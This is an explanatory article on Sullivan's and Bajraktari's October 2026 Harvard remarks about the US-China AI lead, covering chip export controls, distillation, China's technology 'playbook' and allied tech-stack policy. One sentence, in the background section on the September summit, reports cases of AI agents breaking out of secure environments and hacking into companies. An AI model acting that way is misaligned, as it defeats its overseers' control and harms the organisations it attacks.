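# Jake Sullivan and Ylli Bajraktari's warning that the US-China AI gap is narrowing

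## What was said at Harvard on 5 October 2026

The United States and China build most of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and American companies have usually reached each new level of ability first. The size of the American lead, and whether it is shrinking, matters for American policy on chip exports and for whether either country could slow down to make the technology safer. On 5 October 2026, two former White House officials, Jake Sullivan and Ylli Bajraktari, discussed the competition at an evening forum of the Institute of Politics at the Harvard Kennedy School. Sullivan estimated the American lead at about six months. Bajraktari agreed that the United States was ahead on the most advanced models but described the race as "neck and neck".

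Sullivan was President Joe Biden's national security adviser from January 2021 to January 2025. He had previously worked at the State Department and on Biden's vice-presidential staff. He now teaches statecraft at the Kennedy School, according to the Carnegie Endowment's notice for a 29 September online talk, *Can the U.S. Still Lead in Today's World?* (2026). The MIT Center for International Studies' notice for another of his talks, *Starr Forum*, describes AI as a top national security priority during his time in office.

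Bajraktari runs the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonpartisan think tank concerned with American competitiveness in technology. According to the think tank's *Ylli Bajraktari*, his career began at the Defense Department in 2010. He later became chief of staff to H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, and then directed the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to advise on AI and defence.

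The moderator was Graham Allison, who has taught government at Harvard for five decades and specialises in nuclear weapons, Russia and China, according to the Belfer Center's *Graham Allison*. He wrote *Destined for War*, about the danger of war between the United States and China, and has published on AI with the late Henry Kissinger.

The only detailed account of the evening appears to be *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026), a news report by Nathaniel Ko and Kiren Nasta in The Harvard Crimson, the university's student newspaper. It mixes quotation with paraphrase, and it paraphrases some of the most striking claims, including both of Sullivan's figures on chips. A recording would be a better source for the exact wording. The Harvard Institute of Politics streams these forums live on YouTube, according to *Kissinger and the Future of AI ft. Eric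 Schmidt*, its page for an earlier event that Allison took part in.

### The terms of the discussion

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so a model at the frontier in January may be well behind it by December. When people give the gap between the two countries in months, they mean the time between an American model reaching some level of ability and a Chinese model matching it.

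A trained model consists largely of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and modify it. The strongest American models are closed, which means they stay on computers their developers control and customers can use them only through the developers' services.

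*Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train a model and then to run it each time it answers a request. It comes mainly from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the leading ones.

The *export controls* are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The Biden administration introduced the first broad set in October 2022, while Sullivan was national security adviser. Ways round them include smuggling and remote access, in which a Chinese company rents chips in a data centre in another country and uses them over the internet without importing anything.

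*Distillation* means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. A developer sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer doesn't need the stronger model's weights, so distillation works on closed models too. Companies also distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run.

### The months before the forum

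Chinese open-weight models had been in the news since the summer. On 17 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Reuters' *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model* (2026) reported the company's claims that K3 was the largest open-weight system in the world and that its performance approached that of Fable, the frontier model of the American company Anthropic. How close K3 came to Fable depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presented K3 as "Open Frontier Intelligence", claiming that a model anyone could own now had frontier ability.

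The weights followed on 27 July. Chang (2026) reported in *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* that developers could then download K3, adapt it with further training and run it themselves. The release is a good example of China's rapid global rollout of such models, which Bajraktari described.

In September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments on slowing AI development, which the Atlantic Council discussed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). A day later, in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) described the basic worry behind such proposals, which is that AI capabilities are moving faster than most institutions, including governments, can follow. Sullivan's phrase "pacing the frontier" is part of this debate and means deliberately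 limiting how fast the most capable models advance, so that safety work can keep up.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in late September. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, wrote on 22 September that the two presidents would discuss AI policy at the White House later that week, joined by the heads of the biggest AI firms. Hyams, a former chief executive of the job site Indeed who sits on the board of a political group that campaigns for AI guardrails, wanted the two countries to treat safety as a shared priority. He cited recent cases of AI agents breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking into companies, and a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about human extinction. By 30 September, five days before Sullivan and Bajraktari spoke, Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, were assessing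 the summit's outcomes.

### The size of the lead and its cause

"Today the United States still holds a material lead at the frontier," Sullivan said, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said the advantage "nets out to probably somewhere in the order of six months or ...", which is a rough estimate. The newspaper's report does not explain how he reached it. A lead can be measured from the day a company releases a model publicly or from the day the model works internally, and it can be based on one test or many. The report does not specify which of these Sullivan used.

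He attributed the lead largely to American access to advanced chips. He said China produces only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, but smuggling and remote access push its effective share closer to 40%. These remarks, including the figures, are paraphrased rather than quoted. If both percentages are measured against Nvidia's output, about nine tenths of the compute available to China comes from chips it did not make.

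However, the paraphrase does not specify what the second figure is a share of. "Effective share" could refer to Nvidia's output, American compute or the world's compute, and each reading gives a different picture. A count of chips is also a poor measure of compute unless the chips are similarly powerful. The figures are best read as Sullivan's rough sense that China's own factories supply little of what its AI companies use, and that the rest reaches them by routes the United States could try to close. The explanation gives much of the credit to a policy introduced by the administration he served, which is a reason to look for evidence from other sources, though not to think him wrong.

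Bajraktari agreed that the United States remains ahead on frontier models. The newspaper then reports that he described the race as increasingly "neck and neck", quoting only those three words. Taken literally, the phrase means that neither side leads, which seems inconsistent with his agreement that the United States is ahead. He may consider six months a very small lead. Or he may have been thinking of more than frontier models, since his next reported remarks concern how quickly Chinese models spread around the world, and a country can lead in use while trailing in ability. The second reading fits the rest of what he said somewhat better.

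### A narrow gap and a narrowing one

The Harvard Crimson's headline says both men warned of a "narrowing gap", but Sullivan's quoted words do not go that far. He put the gap at six months and, in the remarks the newspaper quotes, gave no earlier figure to compare it with. A six-month gap would mean, for example, that a Chinese model of October 2026 matches an American model of April 2026. That gap has narrowed if it was nine months a year earlier, and widened if it was four. Sullivan came closest to describing a trend with the word "still", which suggests that he thinks the lead could disappear but not that it has begun to.

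The headline and the word "increasingly" come from the newspaper. Bajraktari may well have said that the race was getting closer, and the reporters may have accurately condensed a longer remark, but the quotation describes only a close race. The article's summary, that both men described "a tight race", also describes how close the race is, not whether it is getting closer. So at the forum, Sullivan gave an estimate of the gap and Bajraktari gave, at most, an impression that it is shrinking.

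Even a trend in months can mislead, because the gap could hold steady in months while widening in ability. When models improve faster than they did the year before, a six-month lag leaves the follower further behind in ability than the same lag did a year earlier. Anyone who says the gap has narrowed therefore needs to specify whether they mean in months or in ability.

### The "playbook"

Bajraktari described China's open-weight models as part of a pattern that, in the newspaper's paraphrase, Beijing has followed for years. He said Chinese companies take a technology, "whether they steal it, distill it, or take the IP" (intellectual property), then build it at home, scale up production and "deploy it at a really low cost globally". He named 5G mobile networks, drones and solar panels as earlier cases. "Industry after industry has been crushed because of the Chinese playbook," he said.

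The first step includes both theft and distillation, which are quite different. Stealing a company's weights or trade secrets is a crime, while distillation is a common training technique that may or may not break a company's terms of use. The comparison with solar panels and drones is also imperfect. Chinese manufacturers won those markets by making more products at lower cost. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but running it takes compute, which Sullivan thinks China lacks. Releasing a model's weights openly partly avoids this problem, because whoever downloads the model supplies the chips to run it. This helps explain why a country short of chips might give its models away, and it means that Sullivan's account of the chip shortage and Bajraktari's account of the playbook can both be right.

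### Safety, diplomacy and allies

Much of what Sullivan said concerned the dangers of racing at all. He called Americans' growing scepticism about AI "totally logical", given that the people who build the technology have warned that it could destroy large numbers of jobs and cause human extinction. He argued that policymakers should offer the public a concrete plan with guardrails rather than simply assure them that the benefits will outweigh the harms. Such a plan, he said, might eventually speed up innovation. He also said the message to the public should include a promise "to make sure the gains are broadly shared".

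Sullivan then said that perhaps the most important race of all is "avoiding a race to the bottom", in which each country is so intent on beating the other that "neither side is prepared to take the steps on the safety front". A six-month lead gives the United States a reason to hurry, but he fears hurry on both sides. He also disagreed with a line that the newspaper attributes to Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, that any killer robot ought to be American instead of Chinese. Sullivan said he did not agree that there is "a difference between American killer robots and Chinese killer robots".

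He was more guarded about the prospects for a deal. He thought China was not yet prepared to make one on "pacing the frontier", though the newspaper quotes only those three words and paraphrases the rest. He expected that the two governments would have to negotiate sooner or later, and said he did not believe they would get through this period without "something happening in the way of diplomacy".

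That was a cautious forecast, given that the two presidents had met less than two weeks before. By November the two governments had the task of developing a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, which Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) discusses. Such talks fall well short of an agreement to limit how fast the most capable models advance, so they do not weaken his doubt about China's readiness.

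Bajraktari said the United States must be more "aggressive", a word he used for lack of a better one, in working with its allies and partners to create "some kind of a common technology stack". A technology stack is the set of layers a country needs to use AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. This proposal addresses the playbook more directly than the six-month gap. A government that can get a complete and affordable system from the United States and its partners has less reason to build on a free Chinese model, whichever country has the better model at the time.

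## Why Sullivan sees a real but short lead

In *The Tech High Ground*, an essay for the May/June issue of Foreign Affairs, Sullivan (2026) explained the view of the competition behind his remarks at Harvard. He thinks the contest has no end date, unlike the race to a finish line that Americans tend to picture, in which the first country to reach the next invention wins. A country can be first to an invention and still lose ground if others put it to use faster or control the materials that go into it.

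Sullivan argues that the United States concentrated on breakthroughs and assumed that economic and military power would follow, while China concentrated on production, scale and control of what he calls "nodes of leverage", the inputs that other advanced economies cannot do without, such as processed rare earths, drug ingredients and batteries. In batteries, China captured the supply chain first and then moved ahead in research, and it now makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries. Sullivan saw the same approach in China's new five-year plan, which he discussed on a call that Harvard Kennedy School (2026) held for alumni in early March. He was struck that Beijing meant to keep its huge share of low-end manufacturing while also leading in the most advanced kinds.

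The "high ground" of the title is a position that gives a lasting advantage, and Sullivan wants the United States to hold four. The first is an industrial base that can mass-produce advanced technology as well as invent it, with supply chains spread across allied countries. The second is a military that adopts new technology quickly enough to deter a war, above all over Taiwan. The third is having most of the world build on American technology, from cloud services to safety standards, because China already offers developing countries packages of telecoms equipment, cloud services, surveillance systems and cheap loans. The fourth is a minimum of stability in relations with Beijing.

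Only part of the wider contest depends on having the best model. Sullivan draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that an invention raises productivity only once it spreads through an economy, and he thinks the Soviet Union failed at that stage. So he considers the American lead in AI real but still worries about the contest. The essay is weaker on what to do when the four aims conflict. Chip controls, for instance, protect the industrial base but anger Beijing. Sullivan concedes that there is no formula for the right balance and expects some trial and error.

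### Why the lead exists and why it is short

Sullivan's explanation of the lead begins with compute. In a PBS interview on 9 February 2026, *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S*, he said that China has plenty of talent and data and is better than the United States at building power supply for data centres, but lacks advanced chips. He had made the same point a month earlier in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*, adding that the chip shortage made it hard for Chinese companies to build data centres abroad and serve their models to the rest of the world.

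In both The Verge and a later interview, Sullivan said the chief executive of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model surprised the world in early 2025, had named chips as the firm's main constraint. An executive who wants more chips has a reason to say this, though he is also well placed to know.

Sullivan also explained in the PBS interview why he thinks the lead is short. He said American labs regard distillation as a big problem because, once they release a model, Chinese companies can study it and "pretty rapidly" follow with something close in capability. More compute therefore helps an American company reach a new level first but does little to stop others from following.

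The value of a six-month lead depends on how AI develops. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a former colleague from the Biden administration, had described eight possible futures in an earlier essay, and the PBS interviewer asked about two of them. In one, AI systems begin to improve themselves, and the first country to build such a system could gain a lasting advantage, so a six-month lead might be decisive. In the other, rivals can copy each advance soon after it appears, which would make the lead much less valuable. Sullivan called the copying scenario "totally credible" but did not commit to either. His claim that the contest has no finish line fits rapid copying much better than it fits self-improving AI, which would be close to a finish line.

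None of Sullivan's earlier statements gives the lead in months, so they don't show whether his estimate has changed. In *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*, a summer 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he recalled a White House memorandum from late in his time in office. Its premise was that America led at the frontier, and he added, "We could debate by how much." In February 2026 he said that American models were "still ahead". The March call dealt mostly with summits, Taiwan and Iran, and he gave no estimate. *The Tech High Ground* gives no estimate either, though in it he calls China a "genuine peer competitor".

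His emphasis did change, from sustaining the advantage in 2025, when he also said foreign governments expected the United States to extend it, to how quickly Chinese companies catch up by February. The change could reflect a shrinking lead, or a steady lead that he had come to see as less secure. In these appearances, he first put a figure on the lead in October, when he said "six months or so."

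### "Small yard, high fence"

Sullivan calls the policy behind the chip controls "small yard, high fence". The yard is the set of technologies that the United States refuses to sell to China, and the fence is the strictness of the refusal. In a March 2026 interview with The Wire China, *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China*, he explained that the yard should contain only high-end technologies with national security uses. It includes the most powerful chips for training frontier models and the tools for making advanced chips. Ordinary trade continues outside it, including in many chips for gaming and other commercial purposes.

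Part of the policy predates Sullivan's time in office. The first Trump administration blocked China from obtaining extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which the Dutch company ASML makes and chipmakers use to produce the most advanced chips. In a 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose staff Bajraktari directed, called for tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* credits that report with shaping later policy and the choice of people who carried it out. Sullivan then set up a White House directorate for technology and national security and took personal charge of the subject, as he recalled in ChinaTalk's *Jake Sullivan*. Both speakers at Harvard therefore had some part in the policy that Sullivan credits for the lead.

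In September 2022, a month before he spoke of a small yard, Sullivan said the United States must keep "as large a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies. The Wire China's interviewer thought the two statements quite different. Sullivan replied that his officials already expected AI to transform nearly everything and compute to determine who led in it, so they did not want to sell China chips only one generation behind the best. The yard was small because it held few products, but he wanted a large lead in all of them.

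He says the purpose is to keep a competitor from getting American inputs that it could use against the United States. On The Cognitive Revolution, he added that Chinese technology companies have deep ties to the military, so Washington has no practical way to approve a chip for a hospital and forbid it for a weapon.

The small yard was also meant to signal restraint to Beijing, which could see that Washington had harsher measures available and was choosing not to use them. Sullivan thinks this worked, because China answered the controls with manageable restrictions on gallium and germanium but responded much more heavily to Trump's 145% tariffs. He admits, though, that the Biden administration did not move fast enough to reduce American dependence on Chinese rare earths, so China still had a strong weapon to use later.

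The yard may not have stayed small. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) describes the Commerce Department stacking "increasingly onerous rules on top of rules" until January 2025. Nathan Labenz, who hosts The Cognitive Revolution, suggested to Sullivan that supporters' justification for the controls had grown too, from denying China military applications, to denying it frontier models, and more recently to making sure that America could run many more AI agents.

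Sullivan accepted that generative AI had changed his team's thinking about which technologies to restrict, but he denied wanting to keep AI doctors from Chinese patients. His stated intent is believable, but hospitals, factories and armies use the same chips, so banning even a few products can affect a whole economy.

The second Trump administration then loosened the controls. In August 2025 it reversed its own ban on selling China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the Biden-era rules, according to *Market opens for Nvidia and AMD GPUs following a White House meeting*. In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the far more powerful H200, with the government taking a 25% cut. Sullivan thinks the H200 is clearly among the technologies that should be restricted. He told The Verge that when his team rehearsed an AI arms race in 2022, no scenario had the United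 States rolling back its own controls, which he said was "maybe" a "failure of imagination on my part."

### Whether the controls pushed China to make its own chips

Sullivan disputes the criticism that the controls backfired by giving China a reason to build the chip industry it lacked. He argues in *The Tech High Ground* that Chinese leaders had made domestic chips a top national priority, and had poured public money into them, before anyone in Washington considered the controls. He also doubts that selling chips to China would keep it dependent on them. He told The Verge that Tesla hoped a foothold in China would pay off in the long run, but Chinese carmakers surpassed the Americans. He expects the same to happen to Nvidia.

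The timing is good evidence that the controls did not create China's ambition, but weaker evidence that they did not strengthen it. Even when a government wants a domestic chip industry, its companies may keep buying better chips from abroad. A ban gives Chinese companies a reason to buy Chinese chips, and their orders bring Chinese chipmakers revenue and experience. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) identifies a similar incentive for Chinese policymakers to "double down" on a fully self-reliant supply chain.

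David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, went further, arguing that American export rules had pushed other countries towards Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. He said its designs were at most two years behind the best American ones (Tom's Hardware, *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up*).

Some evidence also supports Sullivan. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Media Briefing* compared Huawei's and Nvidia's published product plans. The speaker said Nvidia's H200 was about six times better than the best chip then available to China, and that China did not plan to match it for two years. Huawei's chip for the following year was going to be worse than its current one. If the controls did spur Chinese chipmakers, the results had been slow.

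Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that China's progress should be compared with what it would have achieved without export controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, his host, Jordan Schneider, guessed that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, would by now have been ahead of Intel. Chhabra is defending his own work, and nobody can observe how China would have done without the controls. But his comparison is the right one, because progress since 2022 does not by itself show that the controls failed. The same caution applies to the trade figures in CNAS's *Did the U.S. Just Lose Its AI Advantage to China?* (2026). Trade in AI-related hardware grew by more than 56% in the first half of 2026 and helped China reach record exports of chips and electronics, but a worldwide boom in data centres could explain much of that.

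Kurt Campbell, Sullivan's former colleague and his guest on the March call, said that China did not want some American chips, because it was wary of relying on them too much. His remark supports Sullivan's view that sales would not create lasting dependence. It also supports the other side, because a government would behave the same way if it had learned from the controls that American supplies could stop at any time.

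The controls most likely made China try harder and also slowed it down. The delay matters more for a lead of about six months in models, but the extra effort could matter more over ten or fifteen years. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* also ties the case for controls to timing. It argues that strict controls are hard to justify without a clear path to superintelligence, because they may not work and would shut American suppliers out of the world's largest chip market.

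Sullivan responds to concerns about the commercial cost by noting that Nvidia was worth less than $400 billion when it objected to the controls in 2022 and several trillion three years later. That growth shows Nvidia could prosper under the controls, but not what it would have earned without them.

### Safety rules and public distrust

Sullivan wants standard tests of AI systems before their release, and he rejects the common view that safety rules would make the United States lose its lead. He expects the tests to help America and its allies move faster, because officials and companies are slower to adopt a technology when they lack confidence in its safety and reliability. "Uncertainty breeds caution," he wrote in *The Tech High Ground*. On PBS he compared AI to the early railways, saying that trains ran slowly until government and industry agreed on basic rules for signals, switches and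 track gauges.

The comparison supports only part of his claim. A common gauge lets one company's trains run on another's track, which would speed up travel even if no train ever crashed. Signals fit his claim better, because a driver who trusts them can go faster. But Sullivan offers no measured case of AI regulation raising adoption in the essay or the interview, so his argument depends on the analogy and on its general plausibility.

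Some of his other remarks count against it. On The Cognitive Revolution, he blamed the American government's slow adoption of AI on culture, bureaucracy and legal obstacles, and safety testing would remove few of these. He called most foreign governments "unsentimental" buyers who look for the best technology and will take the cheaper, more open model if quality is about equal. In *The Tech High Ground*, he concedes that ethical limits on military AI will make it harder to compete because rivals are unlikely to observe them, though he still thinks the limits are essential.

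Safety rules probably speed adoption when buyers fear a failure they cannot assess themselves, but a rule that forbids something buyers already want to do will slow them down.

At Harvard he applied similar reasoning to the public's distrust of AI, which he called "totally logical." The Harvard Crimson mentions no polling behind the remark, which was more about why people distrust AI than how many do.

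The two fears he named, of job losses and of extinction, are separate, and safety testing addresses only the second. It might reassure someone who is afraid of losing control of AI, but a system that works perfectly could still take that person's job. Sullivan seems aware of this. He wrote in the spring that workers "understandably" see AI more as a threat to their jobs than as a tool, and called for investment in training and wage growth. In 2025 he said many people would need better social insurance than the country now offers.

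People can also distrust AI and still rely on it at work. Distrust may do more to slow adoption through politics, if voters demand strict laws or oppose new data centres. Sullivan predicted in 2025 that Congress would act only after AI had done visible damage, such as causing a catastrophe or heavy job losses in key industries. If he is right, rules that the government works out in advance could well be lighter than rules that Congress passes in alarm, which is a better argument for his position than the railways.

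## Why Bajraktari sees a close race

Bajraktari's view of the race goes back to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose staff he directed. In its final report in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not prepared to compete in the AI era and that China could overtake it as the world's AI leader within a decade. The commission closed that October. By the end of the year Bajraktari had launched the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), according to the Belfer Center's *Strategic Competition in the Age of AI*. SCSP continues the commission's work but also covers other technologies, and it treats the years to 2030 as the critical period.

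Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, founded SCSP and has funded it through his family's philanthropy. He also invests in AI and defence companies, some of which could gain from the public spending that SCSP recommends. In November 2024 he told the same Harvard forum, with Allison again moderating, that the United States was falling behind China in the race to develop more powerful AI, The Harvard Crimson (2024) reported. Bajraktari's "neck and neck" was a milder assessment. In 2026 he and Sullivan both put the United States ahead, so either it had recovered since Schmidt spoke or Schmidt had been too pessimistic.

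### SCSP's own ratings

SCSP's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), part of a review of twelve technologies, rated AI "contested", with moderate confidence. American companies had produced most of the large general-purpose models of the previous five years, and private investment in the United States was almost nine times China's in 2023. China had more developers of language models than any other country, but their models competed with America's second tier. SCSP's *Key Findings*, a summary of the same review, nevertheless lists AI among the fields where the United States "maintains leadership".

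SCSP has since replaced that method with its Tech Scorecard. Its analysts choose measures suited to each technology, score both countries from 1 to 5 on each, and give more weight to those they consider most informative. They group the results into innovation, industrial capacity, market strength, talent and "national leverage" (how well a government uses its policies and alliances). There is no overall score, so experts decide who leads based on the five categories. SCSP acknowledges that this introduces subjectivity and that Chinese data may be missing or wrong.

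By late November 2026, SCSP's *State of Competition* (2026) listed scorecards for five technologies, none of them for AI. It gave the United States a slight lead in quantum technology and a shrinking one in biotechnology. In small modular reactors, the United States leads in innovation, but China is faster at turning designs into working reactors. The pattern is similar for self-driving vehicles. China's clearest lead is in manufacturing robotics, where SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* puts the United States narrowly ahead in innovation and well behind in the other four categories.

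The scorecard helps explain why Bajraktari calls the race close even though he agrees that the United States has the best models. SCSP's *The Tech Scorecard Methodology* defines a "US lead" as a decisive advantage that China could not close within five years without major structural change or an unexpected breakthrough. A six-month lead in models falls far short of that, and it would count mainly towards one of the five categories. But the United States would also score well on chips and investment, so it might still come out ahead on an AI scorecard.

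At the Council on Foreign Relations' 2024 event *A Strategy for U.S. Competitiveness in Innovation*, Nicholas Thompson, the chief executive of The Atlantic, asked Bajraktari why he was worried when American companies had the best models, chips and research. Bajraktari replied that China had listed technologies it wanted to dominate years earlier, including AI, and had already pulled ahead in some of the others, including solar power and 5G. He partly blamed American inattention, saying "we closed our eyes". He thought the United States still had a large lead in most areas but should not take it for granted.

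China's factories also support his case. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that China's open models and manufacturing strengthen each other. Free models make it cheap to put AI into factories, logistics and robots, and developers can learn from how it performs there. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also describes a Chinese policy of using AI throughout the economy, although it finds the country's best models several months or more behind. If wide use matters more than having the best model, China could trail on tests for years and still gain as much from AI as the United States.

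### The playbook in three industries

In Bajraktari's account, Chinese companies acquire a foreign technology, learn to build it at home, expand production and then sell it cheaply around the world. *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the middle steps in more detail. Chinese industrial policy tolerates duplication and copycats at first, then quickly expands production around whichever company pulls ahead. This wastes a lot of money, but the surviving companies tend to have very low costs.

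Solar panels fit this account well. Bell Labs produced the first practical silicon solar cell in the United States in 1954. Chinese companies entered the business in earnest only around 2000, when they bought production equipment from Western suppliers and sold panels in Germany, where the government subsidised solar power. Cheap loans and local government support helped them build huge factories. Competition was so fierce that the main subsidiary of Suntech, once the world's largest panel maker, went bankrupt in 2013.

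By 2022 China had more than 80% of every stage of solar panel manufacturing, according to the International Energy Agency. In 2014 American prosecutors charged Chinese military officers with hacking and stealing from SolarWorld, a German panel maker with an American factory. But the alleged hacking happened in 2012, when Chinese companies already dominated the market, so subsidies, scale and competition explain far more of China's dominance than theft does.

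Copying played a larger part in the rise of Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier of 5G equipment. The American company Cisco sued Huawei in 2003 for copying router software, and the case ended the next year after Huawei agreed to change its products. Chinese state banks later offered credit to Huawei's foreign customers, and China's rapid construction of 5G networks gave the company a huge home market. Huawei also spent heavily on its own research.

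Huawei now has roughly 30% of the world telecoms equipment market. Bajraktari recalled in 2024 that most of the world's 5G map had looked red until the United States began to resist the company's expansion. But Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia are still large competitors. "Crushed" better describes the North American industry, which was in trouble well before 5G arrived in 2019. Lucent merged with France's Alcatel in 2006, and Canada's Nortel went bankrupt in 2009.

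Drones are the weakest of his examples, because the Chinese company, DJI, was the innovator, and neither theft nor subsidy does much to explain its success. DJI started in Shenzhen in 2006 and created much of the consumer market with the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone it launched in 2013. Nearby electronics suppliers helped it improve its products and cut prices faster than its rivals could. Its main American competitor, 3D Robotics, stopped making consumer drones in 2016, and estimates commonly put DJI's share of the world market at 70% or more.

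Bajraktari also chose three industries in which China won. CSIS's *China's High-Tech Drive in 10 Charts* describes decades of Chinese industrial policy for chips that brought little progress, with better results in the past five years. Companies from the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and Britain still lead in chip design, advanced manufacturing and chipmaking equipment. CSIS's *Tech Edge* cites jet engines as another field where the American lead has lasted decades. The playbook seems to work best for goods that many companies can make and that become cheaper with volume, and less well where a few foreign suppliers control machines or skills that are very hard to reproduce.

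### Whether AI models fit the pattern

The first and last steps of the playbook are easier with AI models than with solar panels. A company can distil a stronger model, and once it releases its own model's weights, they spread around the world without shipping or tariffs.

The middle steps are harder to repeat. An installed solar panel needs only sunlight, but anyone who downloads a free model still has to supply the chips to run it, mainly AI accelerators. *Tech Edge* puts the American share of the accelerator market at 90%, so the user of a Chinese model may well buy them from Nvidia. The model can therefore spread widely while earning its developer little, and an American company may profit from its success.

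Models also go out of date much faster than solar panels, and a Chinese developer needs more compute each time it tries to catch up. A solar manufacturer with the lowest costs keeps most of its customers even if a rival makes a slightly better panel. But many AI users don't need the best model, and a cheap one that is a few months old may be enough for them.

Chinese open-weight models also require less trust than Huawei's equipment. Several governments barred Huawei from their 5G networks because they feared spying, and Bajraktari said in 2024 that the company was "probably" building back doors into its equipment. An organisation that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines does not have to send any data to China. The model could still contain hard-to-find flaws or political bias, but this is a smaller worry than having a foreign supplier maintain the national phone network.

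It's also easier to replace a model than thousands of antennas. China would gain a firmer hold on customers by selling the model as part of a package. Cronin (2026), in *How US Can Counter China's Emerging Tech Trap*, argues that Beijing is now trying to do this, with an offer that runs from chips and cloud services to technical standards and workforce training. He expects countries to find it harder to leave the more of it they adopt. Such a package would resemble 5G much more closely than a free download does.

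American companies' models still held the vast majority of the global market in early 2026, according to SCSP's *Answering the Call*. But American companies once led in solar panels too, so their current market share does not rule out the decline that Bajraktari fears.

### A common technology stack

Bajraktari proposes that the United States respond by building a technology stack with its allies. In the remarks The Harvard Crimson reported, he did not specify the stack's layers, its members or who would pay for it. In 2024 he said the United States must lead in six technologies: AI, chips, advanced networks, energy, biotechnology and advanced manufacturing. The first four could serve as layers of such a stack. SCSP also published a report in 2025 on a technology compact with India, so he may want to include partners that are not treaty allies.

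The United States could not supply every layer alone. The most advanced chips depend on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories, and the main alternatives to Huawei's 5G equipment come from Sweden, Finland and South Korea. CSIS's *An “America First” Tech Stack Cannot Be America Alone* therefore recommends that Washington promote allied companies' products along with American ones, and that this effort cover wireless networks, satellite broadband and smart-city systems. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* likewise warns that policymakers concentrate on chips, cloud services and models while China strengthens its position in lower layers.

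Paying for the stack may be harder than designing it. The Atlantic Council notes that China already combines technology exports with state-backed finance, and that Huawei's cloud business has marketed AI packages in Saudi Arabia. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) wants Washington to expand the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, two government agencies that help finance business abroad. American taxpayers would then carry some of the risk, but buyers would still pay for most of what they received.

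### Pax Silica and the AI export programme

The Trump administration is already pursuing something similar through two policies. Pax Silica, which Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg leads, brings together countries along the AI supply chain, from minerals to chips. The AI export programme helps American companies sell complete AI systems abroad.

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* lists eight countries that joined the United States at the start: Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia. The Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) omits the Netherlands and the Emirates from its account of that day. Membership has since grown to 25.

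India's entry into Pax Silica shows how far American policy has moved. In January 2025 the Biden administration put India in a second tier of countries that needed licences for advanced chips. Pax Silica instead promises trusted partners access to the full stack and has so far attached no licensing requirement, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). However, the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the agreement a non-binding declaration of intent with no new semiconductor policies.

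The export programme has stricter terms. According to the Atlantic Council, a package meets the American-content test if at least 51% of its hardware, by value, is American. Americans must also own most of the intellectual property in the model, and if the model is open-weight, an American company must provide integration and support. Allied companies can take part, but mostly as suppliers to an American product. The "common" stack Bajraktari described would presumably give them a larger share.

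Many of the objections stem from that imbalance. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Hard Part Won't Be Exporting US AI* (2025) warns that ready-made packages treat countries as clients rather than partners. The New Lines Institute thinks the policy often conflicts with other countries' own plans for AI, which could lead them to keep parallel ties with China. Howell's *Pax Silica* (2026) calls the initiative a "cartel" that Britain joined without public debate. The article is openly partisan, but the lack of debate would also matter to people who support the policy.

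Partners have also noticed that the United States doesn't always follow the restraint it asks of them, Pablo Chavez of the Center for a New American Security writes in CEPA's *Pax Silica*. It wants them to coordinate export controls, yet it lets Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

A partner might also worry about losing access. The Star's *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep* (2026) reported in July that Helberg had defended brief curbs on foreign access to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, saying they were meant to keep infrastructure safe. That may have been a good reason, but the curbs showed foreign customers that they can lose access to a closed American model, whereas nobody can withdraw a Chinese open-weight model from a country that has already downloaded it.

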